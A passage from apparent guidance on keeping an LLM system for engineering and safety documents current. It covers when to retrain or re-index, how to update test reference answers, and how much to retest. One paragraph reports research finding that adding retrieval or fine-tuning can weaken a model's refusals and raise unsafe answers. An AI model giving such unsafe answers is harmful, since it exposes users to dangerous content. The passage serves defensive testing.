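| A standard is revised | Replace quoted clauses and outdated examples | Load the new edition and archive the old one | Correct the affected labels and retrain |
| A document is withdrawn | Find and delete any extracts | Remove it from the index and from saved copies | Retrain from the original model without examples that relied on it |
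| The base model is retired | Retest and perhaps revise the prompt | Retest; keep the index if the embedding model stays | Retrain on a new model, then run every test |

Withdrawing a document is hardest with a fine-tuned model, because nobody can simply delete it from the model's weights. The firm should record which documents each training example relied on, or it won't know which examples to remove. Changing the embedding model in a RAG system means recomputing every chunk's embedding, since embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

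The test's reference answers need updating as well. If a revised standard cuts an interval from twelve months to six and the reference answer is still twelve, the test will fail a correct system and pass an outdated one.

How much to retest depends on the change, as under DO-330. After a new edition, the team can rerun the questions about changed clauses and a sample of the rest. A new base model calls for the full test because results vary widely between models. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse the same three systems, and the models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. They also found that one apparent improvement disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings, so a team should run each version more than once.

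The team should compare the old and new versions of the system case by case. Both might answer 270 of 300 questions correctly, yet the new version could get ten wrong that the old one got right, including one where a wrong answer is dangerous. For a hosted model, rerunning the same few dozen questions each week can reveal a change that the provider hasn't announced.

Retrieved text and fine-tuning can each weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) reports that adding retrieval sharply increased unsafe answers in most of the 11 models tested, even when the documents were harmless. Those models are now old, and in newer tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the effect of harmless documents varied by model. A firm should therefore repeat its tests of harmful requests after adding retrieval or fine-tuning a model, rather than rely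 on the original developer's results.

Updating the system doesn't correct documents that engineers have already approved with its help. The source links that Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose would help find what needs correcting. For example, if the alarm timing of an infusion pump changes, the software finds the hazards, risk controls and tests that depend on the old timing, and experts review and approve them again.
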